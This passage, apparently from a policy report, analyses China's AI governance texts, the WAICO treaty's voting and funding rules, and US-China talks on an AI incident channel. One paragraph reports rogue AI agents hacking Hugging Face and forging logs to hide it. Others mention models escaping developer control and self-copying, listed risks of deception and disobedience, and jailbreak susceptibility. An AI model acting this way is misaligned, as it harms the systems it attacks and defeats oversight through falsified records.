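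The Assembly opened talks on a nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and which entered into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Supporters value the stigma the treaty attaches to nuclear weapons, but it has not removed a single warhead. An AI treaty negotiated over American and Chinese objections would probably do as little to limit frontier systems. It could do more if it covered things its members control, such as what their governments buy and which data centres they agree to host.

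## China's proposals from 2023 to 2025

China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but it has also developed its own position, issuing four texts addressed to other countries between October 2023 and July 2025. None creates a legal obligation. They matter to a drafter because they show Chinese negotiators' starting positions, and because the proposal for WAICO came out of the same effort.

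### What the four texts ask of states

President Xi announced the first text at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China's UN ambassador sent it to the secretary-general within days, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records.

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that countries that supply AI should obey the laws of the countries that receive it, and should not use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and for the technology to be available on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which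 would cover American limits on chip exports. It also asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI.

The second text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), came from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Most of its statements begin with "we agree" or "we advocate", but it lists no signatories, so nobody can hold a particular government to it. It encourages countries to test AI according to its level of risk and to work together against AI-generated disinformation. It omits the first text's passages on military AI and open source.

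Foreign minister Wang Yi presented the third text, the *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), at the UN that September. It lists ten Chinese actions, including joint laboratories, help with data infrastructure and work on AI in more languages. Nine of the ten begin with a statement that China "is ready to" act, which commits it to little. Only one contains a number and a deadline: ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

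The fourth text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is much broader than the others. Its thirteen points introduce or greatly expand several subjects, including energy and water standards for AI, the use of AI in public services, and the work of international standards bodies. The plan also suggests that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. It replaces the earlier complaint about exclusive groups with a milder call to remove "technology barriers".

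| | October 2023 | July 2024 | September 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Obey local laws; no interference through AI | Adds respect for social systems, religion and culture | "Sovereign equality", in a list of principles | Respect for sovereignty and "developmental differences" |
| The UN | Discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework | The "main channel" | Central to development cooperation; risk standards under the UN | The "main channel"; support for the scientific panel and the dialogue |
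| Access for developing countries | Equal rights, more voice, assistance | Fair distribution of infrastructure | Ten Chinese actions | Leading AI countries should build infrastructure and laboratories with others |
| Open source | Make AI available on open-source terms | Not mentioned | Build open-source communities "in a responsible manner" | Shared platforms with safety guidelines; open flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
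| Safety | AI "always remains under human control" | Human decision-making and supervision | Joint risk assessment | Testing, shared information, emergency response; no mention of human control |

Two of these changes would matter in a negotiation. First, the promise of openness became conditional, and the word "non-sensitive" lets a government decide later what to withhold. Second, the safety passages became more practical, but the one sentence about keeping AI under human control disappeared. Wang still used the phrase in the speech introducing the third text, so China had not abandoned the idea, but by 2025 it was no longer asking other states to endorse it in these documents.

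China's plans for an institution changed too. In 2023 it supported discussing one within the UN framework, but on the day the thirteen-point plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate world AI cooperation organisation, which the plan does not mention. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Li argued AI governance was fragmented and countries needed a framework with broad consensus. The government was already considering Shanghai for the headquarters. Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2025 and said the body should work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

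### The Group of Friends, BRICS and the training centres

In September 2024, Wang proposed a UN "group of friends" (an informal set of countries that back a shared cause) for AI capacity building. China and Zambia co-chaired its first meeting that December. Representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Attending did not make these countries members or commit them to anything. More than 70 countries sent people to a group event in May 2025 (China Association for Science and Technology's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025)), and the UN's technology envoy spoke at another a year later (Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026)).

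The BRICS group of large emerging economies, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, gave China a second channel for its proposals. The AI statement that BRICS leaders adopted in July 2025 shares much of China's language on the UN, sovereignty and open source. The other members also added points that the four Chinese texts leave out, such as fair payment for copyright holders and detailed protection for workers. The leaders called for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence, but their stated worry was that a few actors would own it, not that people would lose control of it. They also wanted to avoid duplication in AI governance "at all costs", less than three weeks before Li proposed his new organisation.

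Training is the most concrete part of the offer. Officials from nearly 40 countries attended the first workshop, which China ran with the UN Secretariat in Shanghai in 2024. Chatham House reports that the cooperation centres due to provide the roughly 5,000 training places work through forums China leads or belongs to, including BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and through China's ties with ASEAN and the African Union. A centre for BRICS countries opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and there is another for Laos.

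The numbers of workshops and training places are weak evidence of results. China's planning agency has published a collection of case studies three years running (China Daily, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026), but the agency chooses the cases. A better measure would be how many trainees still work on AI for their own governments or firms two years later.

### China's safety bodies

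China's counterpart to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, an official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Its Chinese name puts development before safety and is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

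Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which draws on dozens of interviews. They found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. This structure meant the government did not have to choose between several groups that wanted the role. Some members do test models for content the government considers harmful and for dangerous abilities such as advising on chemical weapons, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

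The people involved in CnAISDA have more influence than the association itself. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, told the 2024 Shanghai conference that humans would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, appears closely connected to the association. Its leaders credibly say that they have the government's support, although Singer and colleagues could not establish the exact relationship. In July 2026 the association ran a closed-door session on frontier AI and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026)). A foreign institute can usefully compare test methods with CnAISDA, but the association's agreement would not commit a Chinese regulator.

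TC260, a standards committee under the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 version added a principle on preventing loss of control. According to China Daily, one Chinese specialist explained that the principle guards against runaway risks to human survival. The framework does not bind companies, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In February 2026, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

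TC260 went further in September 2026, warning that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement at a speed that might exceed human control. It also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the American research institute MIRI, quotes this alongside statements by senior officials. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it selects the most encouraging evidence.

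Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control" in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. She was not sure he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a real shift in emphasis as Chinese models approached the frontier, but noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

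China's most specific warnings are therefore in speeches and technical documents, and the 2025 plan contains no comparable requests to states. A negotiator could propose TC260's own descriptions of deception and self-improvement as treaty definitions. Chinese diplomats would find it awkward to call these a Western invention, and their response would show how widely the concern is shared outside the technical committees.

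### Competing explanations of China's motives

Chinese officials say they are responding to unequal access to AI. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024), China's foreign minister said that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony". President Lula of Brazil said similarly at the 2025 BRICS summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). The inequality is real, and China's offer of training and infrastructure addresses it. But China also has a self-interested reason to oppose chip controls and "exclusive groups", because it is the main target of both.

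Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, sees China's proposals as an attempt to spread state-centred norms. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China used to seek influence mostly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and now wants to reshape the rules as well. In Basu's view, the exports build China's power and the diplomacy makes its approach to governance respectable. American cuts to cyber diplomacy have left China more room to pursue this. Basu also warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest for users in any country.

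The texts' wording gives him some support. None of the four contains the phrase "human rights". China wanted other countries' votes for its 2024 resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted, and that text calls for the full protection of human rights. The 2023 Initiative listed democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but the later texts omit them.

The sovereignty language is weaker evidence. The G20 ministers' statement drafted under American leadership in 2026 also protects each country's right to govern technology as it likes. China doesn't ask anyone to censor in its texts, though they would shield a government that does. Basu himself accepts that online controls have spread mainly for domestic reasons. A country with enough skilled engineers can also modify an open-weight model to remove some of the censorship, which it can't do with a closed one.

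A third view is based on how developing countries respond to China's offer. Basu himself says they use Chinese products and attend the seminars without accepting the whole vision, and that many also want human rights safeguards. He wrote this two months before 29 countries signed the WAICO treaty, so his remark that they had not backed China's new institution is out of date, but his wider point still looks right. Lawfare likewise says countries that adopt AI models are deliberately hedging between suppliers. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained in November 2026 on the Russian draft resolution that China supported.

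This third view explains the recipients' behaviour better than the other two, but it leaves China's motives open. Both motives could drive the same policy. Alibaba's open Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, by Chatham House's account, and many of their users could not have afforded an American equivalent. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called this popularity a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* also gives commercial reasons for open release. It helps start-ups attract investment and talent, and a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve every user themselves.

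### Evidence that would separate the explanations

How China acts when sharing AI works against its interests would help show why it shares. Officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that rules may vary with a model's risk. By October 2026 China had new AI export controls, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight". A limit that applied to every foreign user and followed published safety tests would suggest that China is concerned about misuse, while exemptions for governments that vote with China would suggest that it is seeking influence.

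A recipient country can also read its contract before signing to see whether Chinese help would make it dependent on the vendor. If a data centre built with that help can run American or European models, and local engineers learn to maintain it, the country can change supplier later. The help provides access but also creates dependence if the equipment works only with Chinese software and the vendor holds the data.

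To test Basu's argument, researchers could collect the workshops' course materials and see how much time goes to controlling online content and how much to subjects such as crop forecasting. They could then compare the AI laws of participating countries with those of similar countries that did not take part, before and after the workshops. A rise in censorship among participants would prove little by itself, because many governments were already increasing censorship.

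Disagreements with China would help show what the Group of Friends is for. Lingua Sinica argues that in Chinese diplomatic language "friendship" usually carries an expectation that the friend will accommodate China's core interests. If the group works this way, countries that break with China on AI should lose invitations and training places. Zambia's abstention is an early case to watch, though AI procedure at the UN matters far less to China than Taiwan does.

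## The World AI Cooperation Organization: what its treaty lets it do

WAICO gives China's offer of training and shared technology a treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai. States signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Premier Li proposed the organisation. The agreement gives the organisation a wide range of tasks but hardly any power over its members. It leaves the budget and working rules to a council that could legally begin with three members, so the states that join first may decide much for those that join later.

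### Who signed and who stayed out

Twenty-nine states signed at the ceremony in Shanghai. Dominica signed on 30 July and seven others the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a European project that follows standardisation in China, lists all 37:

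| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Congo (Brazzaville), Cameroon, Senegal, Algeria | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
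| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

China counted 38 founding members in November, so one more state has apparently signed since. The title "founding member" is mostly honorary for now, because a signatory can vote only after it has also agreed to be bound by the treaty.

No member of the G7 or the EU is on the list. The American absence is unsurprising, since the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, expects the EU never to be interested, because its AI Act already gives it binding rules. He thinks the organisers care little about this because they are mainly courting Asia and Africa. But WAICO contains only one of the two leading AI powers, and none of the countries that make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them.

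Some developing countries are missing too. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not among the 37, although they belong to BRICS and Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of that group. India may have stayed out because it competes with China to speak for the Global South and hosted its own AI summit in February. Other governments may be waiting, since membership stays open and a state that joins in two years will know how much it has to pay and who runs the staff.

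Countries can sign the treaty without formally taking sides. Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reported that membership would not affect members' cooperation with third parties.

### Whether the treaty is in force

Under Article 15, the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China ratified it first, by a vote of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government then accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, and states often use it when their own law doesn't require a vote in parliament.

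That makes two states, and it is unclear whether a third has followed, so a government should not assume either that the treaty is in force or that it isn't. Russia sent its notice to the Chinese government, which suggests that China's foreign ministry keeps the official count and could give a definite answer.

The organisation is not yet fully running. Beijing said in November that preparations were continuing, EconoTimes reported. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has proposed holding the first session in Astana, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ*.

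The low ratification threshold makes it almost certain that the treaty will enter into force early, so its entry into force will be little evidence of how much support it has. Magliveras warns that WAICO's future will be in doubt if the number of ratifications doesn't grow well beyond three.

### Purposes and functions

Article 2 sets out four purposes, in Magliveras's account of the text:

- develop and apply AI in a human-centred way, and make it available to all;
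- expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI;
- narrow the gap in access to AI technologies and services;
- deal jointly with AI's risks and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists what it may do. It can run a platform that matches what some members need with what others supply, help members build skills, and "align and coordinate" their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. It can also encourage joint research and open-source work, promote convergence with the UN's AI process, and cooperate with other international organisations. A member could refuse to take part in any of these activities without obviously breaking the treaty.

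The limit to civilian AI keeps weapons off the agenda, as it does for the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. But police forces are normally civilian, so the limit would not prevent a member from asking for help with facial recognition or online censorship.

WAICO's first priorities are narrower than its purposes. Xinhua named three: capacity building, matching supply with demand (which includes policy dialogue and shared best practices), and supporting the UN's role. Testing AI systems and responding to incidents are not listed, although Article 2 would give the Council grounds to work on both. A government that wants WAICO to take safety seriously could propose an incident-reporting group at the first session and see who supports it.

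### How the Council votes

Article 5 gives WAICO only two main organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Under Article 6, the Council makes decisions, and its chairperson is elected at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. According to SESEC, the Council may also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. An undecided government could therefore ask to observe before deciding whether to join.

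Article 7 requires at least two-thirds of all members for a quorum. The Council decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" is enough. That works out as follows:

| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Yes votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
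| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures. He writes that with 29 members, any 13 votes will carry a decision, and that with three members, a single vote could be enough. Both figures are too low if everyone present votes. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the Council needs 14 votes. With two members voting, two-thirds is 1.3, so both must agree.

Abstentions can make his figures correct. In UN practice, "present and voting" means members that vote yes or no. On that reading, a proposal passes if it has at least twice as many yes votes as no votes, however many members abstain. Suppose that 20 of 29 members attend:

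- 14 in favour and 6 against: passes.
- 13 in favour and 7 against: fails.
- 13 in favour, 6 against and 1 abstaining: passes.
- 7 in favour, 3 against and 10 abstaining: passes, with under a quarter of the membership in support.

With two of three members present, one vote in favour and one abstention would also pass. Magliveras's single vote is therefore possible, but only if the other member does not object. For 29 members, the minimum is below 13, since more abstentions would lower the number.

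Diplomats often abstain when they dislike a proposal but don't want to offend its sponsor. In WAICO, abstaining would make the proposal easier to pass. Members could limit the problem in the Council's rules of procedure, for example by requiring at least a third of all members to vote in favour of important decisions. They would first have to check that the agreement allows such a rule.

No country, including China, has a veto under this voting rule. With 38 members present and voting, blocking a decision would take 13 of them. China will have influence in other ways, because it proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and has so far made most of the offers of help.

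The order in which states ratify may matter more than the formula. If the Council met as soon as the treaty was in force, it could have three members, two of them China and Russia. Any two members could then outvote the third and adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations before most signatories had a vote. China has reason not to do this, because it wants WAICO to look like a joint project. Still, a signatory that cares about those rules should either ratify quickly or ask for a promise that the Council will postpone adopting them until, say, twenty states have joined.

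### Money, joining and leaving

Article 9 lets WAICO raise money from several sources, including annual contributions from members. The Council sets these contributions according to the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds the choice of a postal model puzzling, but it does give members a ready-made scale, so they don't have to negotiate a new one.

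WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it can sell services.

Donations from companies will need the most care. WAICO plans a platform to match countries that need AI with suppliers, some of which may also be donors. If a cloud company pays for the platform and then wins contracts through it, members will have trouble telling the platform's advice from marketing. Members could ask the Council to publish every gift above a modest amount and to keep donors out of decisions about which products the platform recommends.

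The balance between the annual contributions and the gifts also matters, because an organisation that relies on donations is less able to plan its own work than one funded by members' regular dues. It tends to do what its donors will pay for, as has happened at the World Health Organization. China could keep to the contribution scale and still supply most of WAICO's money as gifts.

Under Article 10, any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no entry conditions, such as a human rights record or an AI law, but the Council must approve each application. Article 17 lets a member leave with at least a year's written notice. A departing member must still meet its existing obligations, including unpaid contributions. Leaving is therefore slow but not difficult, and a member that loses interest could also stay and do very little.

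### Whether WAICO can bind, inspect or penalise its members

Magliveras discusses nine of the agreement's articles. None of them lets the Council make laws for its members, send inspectors to a data centre or punish a state that ignores its advice.

Members' clearest obligation is to pay an annual contribution set by the Council. If consensus fails, the Council could set it by vote, so a member might have to pay a contribution it opposed. Many international organisations suspend the voting rights of members that fall far behind on their dues, but the articles that Magliveras describes contain no such penalty. A government considering ratification should check the remaining articles for one, and for any clause on settling disputes.

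Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding principles or guidelines on AI without a new treaty, and he asks what would happen if it did. This seems unlikely under the present agreement, because an international organisation has only the powers its members give it, and "align and coordinate" is a weak basis for ordering a state to change its laws. He cites no article that makes the Council's decisions on AI policy binding on members.

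WAICO could affect members' laws indirectly. For example, its experts might write a standard for testing medical AI, and Kenya or Malaysia might then require the test by law. That law would bind companies in the country, and the country's parliament could repeal it without the country having to leave WAICO. Members could also negotiate a separate treaty at WAICO's headquarters, but each would have to consent to that treaty too.

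A July report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that would not put "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording leaves room for constraints that someone later considers necessary, but for now it seems meant mainly to attract governments that fear being told what to do.

### What it might become

WAICO will most likely become a platform for training, technology deals and some work on standards. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, collects three experts' views. One of them, Veronika Blablová, thinks that on present evidence WAICO groups together AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it is a mistake to see it mainly as a rule-making body. At the launch, Xi announced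 training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system, but China could provide all of these without a new organisation. WAICO will add something if other members also provide courses or equipment, or if a country gets help that it couldn't have got from Beijing directly.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues that institutions shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks. He thinks WAICO could make state control of information seem normal, and that its members could then promote that approach in more influential forums. Blablová expects norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. Both mechanisms are plausible, but WAICO has not yet published any courses or standards, so they remain predictions.

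Blablová also sees a possible benefit. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. Many of WAICO's members are customers that Chinese developers want. If the members demanded better testing before adopting a model, those developers would have a commercial reason to improve.

But the supply of cheap models may not last. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, points out that companies that give away their models struggle to charge much for them, and that fierce competition in China keeps profits low. WAICO can match a ministry with a free model, but if the developer runs out of money, someone else has to pay for updates and security fixes.

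WAICO might also become a caucus that prepares common positions for the UN. Its 38 states are about a fifth of the UN's members. If all 193 members voted on a question that needed a two-thirds majority, 65 votes would block it, and the group would supply more than half of them. The Group of 77 and China is already a much larger bloc, but WAICO could add a permanent office that works only on AI and can send members a draft months before a UN meeting.

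WAICO's link to the UN would help it in that role. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026) reports that he told Wang Yi the UN would support it. His successor may be less supportive. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could take part in the UN's Global Dialogue as an organisation, alongside its members. He also imagines the UN's scientific panel using WAICO's work to draft a legal instrument, but the panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

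The members don't yet vote as a bloc, as Zambia's abstention on the Russian draft showed.

WAICO's first year of decisions should show which role it is taking on:

| Sign | Platform for training and standards | Caucus for UN positions | Source of binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Most of it goes to courses, equipment and joint projects | Small, and spent mainly on meetings and policy staff | Pays for legal work and for checking members' compliance |
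| Staff | Trainers, engineers and project managers | Diplomats, with people in New York or Geneva | Treaty lawyers and auditors |
| First Council decisions | A list of projects with costs and dates | A common position before the UN dialogue in May 2027 | A text that members "shall" follow, with a duty to report |
| What members do next | Use the systems and keep the trained people | Vote together at the UN, even when it costs them something | Change their laws and accept outside checks |

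A binding role would require the largest change, probably an amendment or a second treaty. The other two roles could develop together, and upcoming UN meetings offer an early test of the caucus. If WAICO's members submit nearly identical comments before the Global Dialogue's New York session in May 2027, or before the review that follows it, their governments have started using WAICO to coordinate.

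SESEC reported that WAICO had not yet settled who would lead it. A secretary-general from Brazil or Indonesia, with open recruitment and published accounts, would make it easier for hesitant countries to join. If Chinese officials on loan from their ministries fill most of the senior posts, other members will have trouble directing its work, whatever share of the votes they hold.

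## Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States stayed out of WAICO but talks with China directly. These talks began in May 2024 and restarted under President Trump in 2026. The two governments have agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and have promised each other a channel for AI incidents. They have not agreed on any limit on what either country may build.

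### What each meeting produced

The Geneva talks of May 2024 followed an understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in San Francisco six months earlier. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety. The North America department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, with technology regulators in a supporting role. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mainly wanted to steady the relationship, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks. The two sides issued no joint statement and planned no joint project.

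In November 2024, after Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima, the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest agreement the two countries have made on AI, and it was probably easy to make, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It covers the decision to use a weapon but not the software that interprets radar data beforehand, so an officer could still decide to launch because of a false warning from an AI system.

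Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. After the Beijing meeting in May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed aircraft, beef and soybeans but did not mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental AI dialogue a few days later. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to talk about guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more enthusiastic, and said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

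Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York on 20 September, as part of wider trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the Chinese account. The leaders endorsed the dialogue a few days later in Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of the eight. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version.

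| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive"; raised misuse of AI, including by China | "In-depth, professional, and constructive"; objected to US restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | The two leaders agreed to launch an AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November"; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November"; a channel for "AI incidents" |
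| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump: "minimum guardrails"; Bessent: humans take part in military decisions | Xi: more coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The disagreement over the name could matter because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But under the usual definition, there would not yet be anything to report through a channel for "SI incidents". Drafters should use the Chinese term or define the American one.

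It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month.

### What the incident channel would carry

The United States proposed the channel. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent suggested each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Cyberattacks were a particular worry. Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Washington had also floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks that use AI.

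The governments left the details for later. Chinese negotiators said time had been short, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media. The commentary gives a sensible list of what remains to be settled: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government stays silent. Before the November deadline for the talks was close, Bessent was still describing the channel in general terms, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it.

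| Question | What officials have said | What they still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious incidents involving a country's own models | What "serious" means, and whether near misses count |
| Who decides | Nothing in public | Whether the sender judges alone or both use an agreed list |
| Who sends and receives | Bessent and He have led the talks | Which office answers at three in the morning |
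| How fast | Promptly | The number of hours, and when the clock starts |
| What follows | Nothing in public | Whether the receiver may ask questions, and what silence costs |

An attack in July 2026 shows why the definition of "serious" matters. Nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done. If "serious" means direct harm to the other country, Washington might have had no duty to tell Beijing. If it means that a model has escaped its developer's control, this was exactly the kind of case the channel is for. A 24-hour deadline also does little good if it starts only when a company tells its government, and the company takes a month to do so.

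A different kind of incident, a chatbot's error, may already have come close to causing a clash. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, recounts a CNN report that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship. It wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding before a senior analyst found that the report was baseless. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Wang suggests that the incident led to the channel, because CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. But Reuters had reported the planning for those talks in July, so the timing of CNN's story is weak evidence of a link.

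### What made the Cold War channels work

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, the Americans had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The hotline was a teletype link, not a telephone, so both sides had a written text and time to translate it. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might have seen the aircraft anyway, but they needed an explanation of why the aircraft were there.

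Two later agreements set out what each side had to do. Under a 1971 agreement, each side had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Each side also had to give advance notice of missile launches beyond its territory in the other's direction. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred ships' captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

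These arrangements did not try to end the rivalry, and neither navy had to give up a ship. The rules covered events that the other side could often see for itself. Professionals who faced the same dangers ran the arrangements without much publicity. Recent events had also frightened both governments.

The comparison with Cold War encounters at sea only partly fits AI. American and Soviet crews could see each other's destroyers, but almost nobody can see a model copying itself inside a company's data centre, and even the company's own government can't. An alert may also reveal a weakness that the receiver could exploit. For example, if Washington warns Beijing that a model has found a flaw in banking software, China learns about the flaw. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to share only what the other side needs to defend itself, and by letting the sender give technical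 details later.

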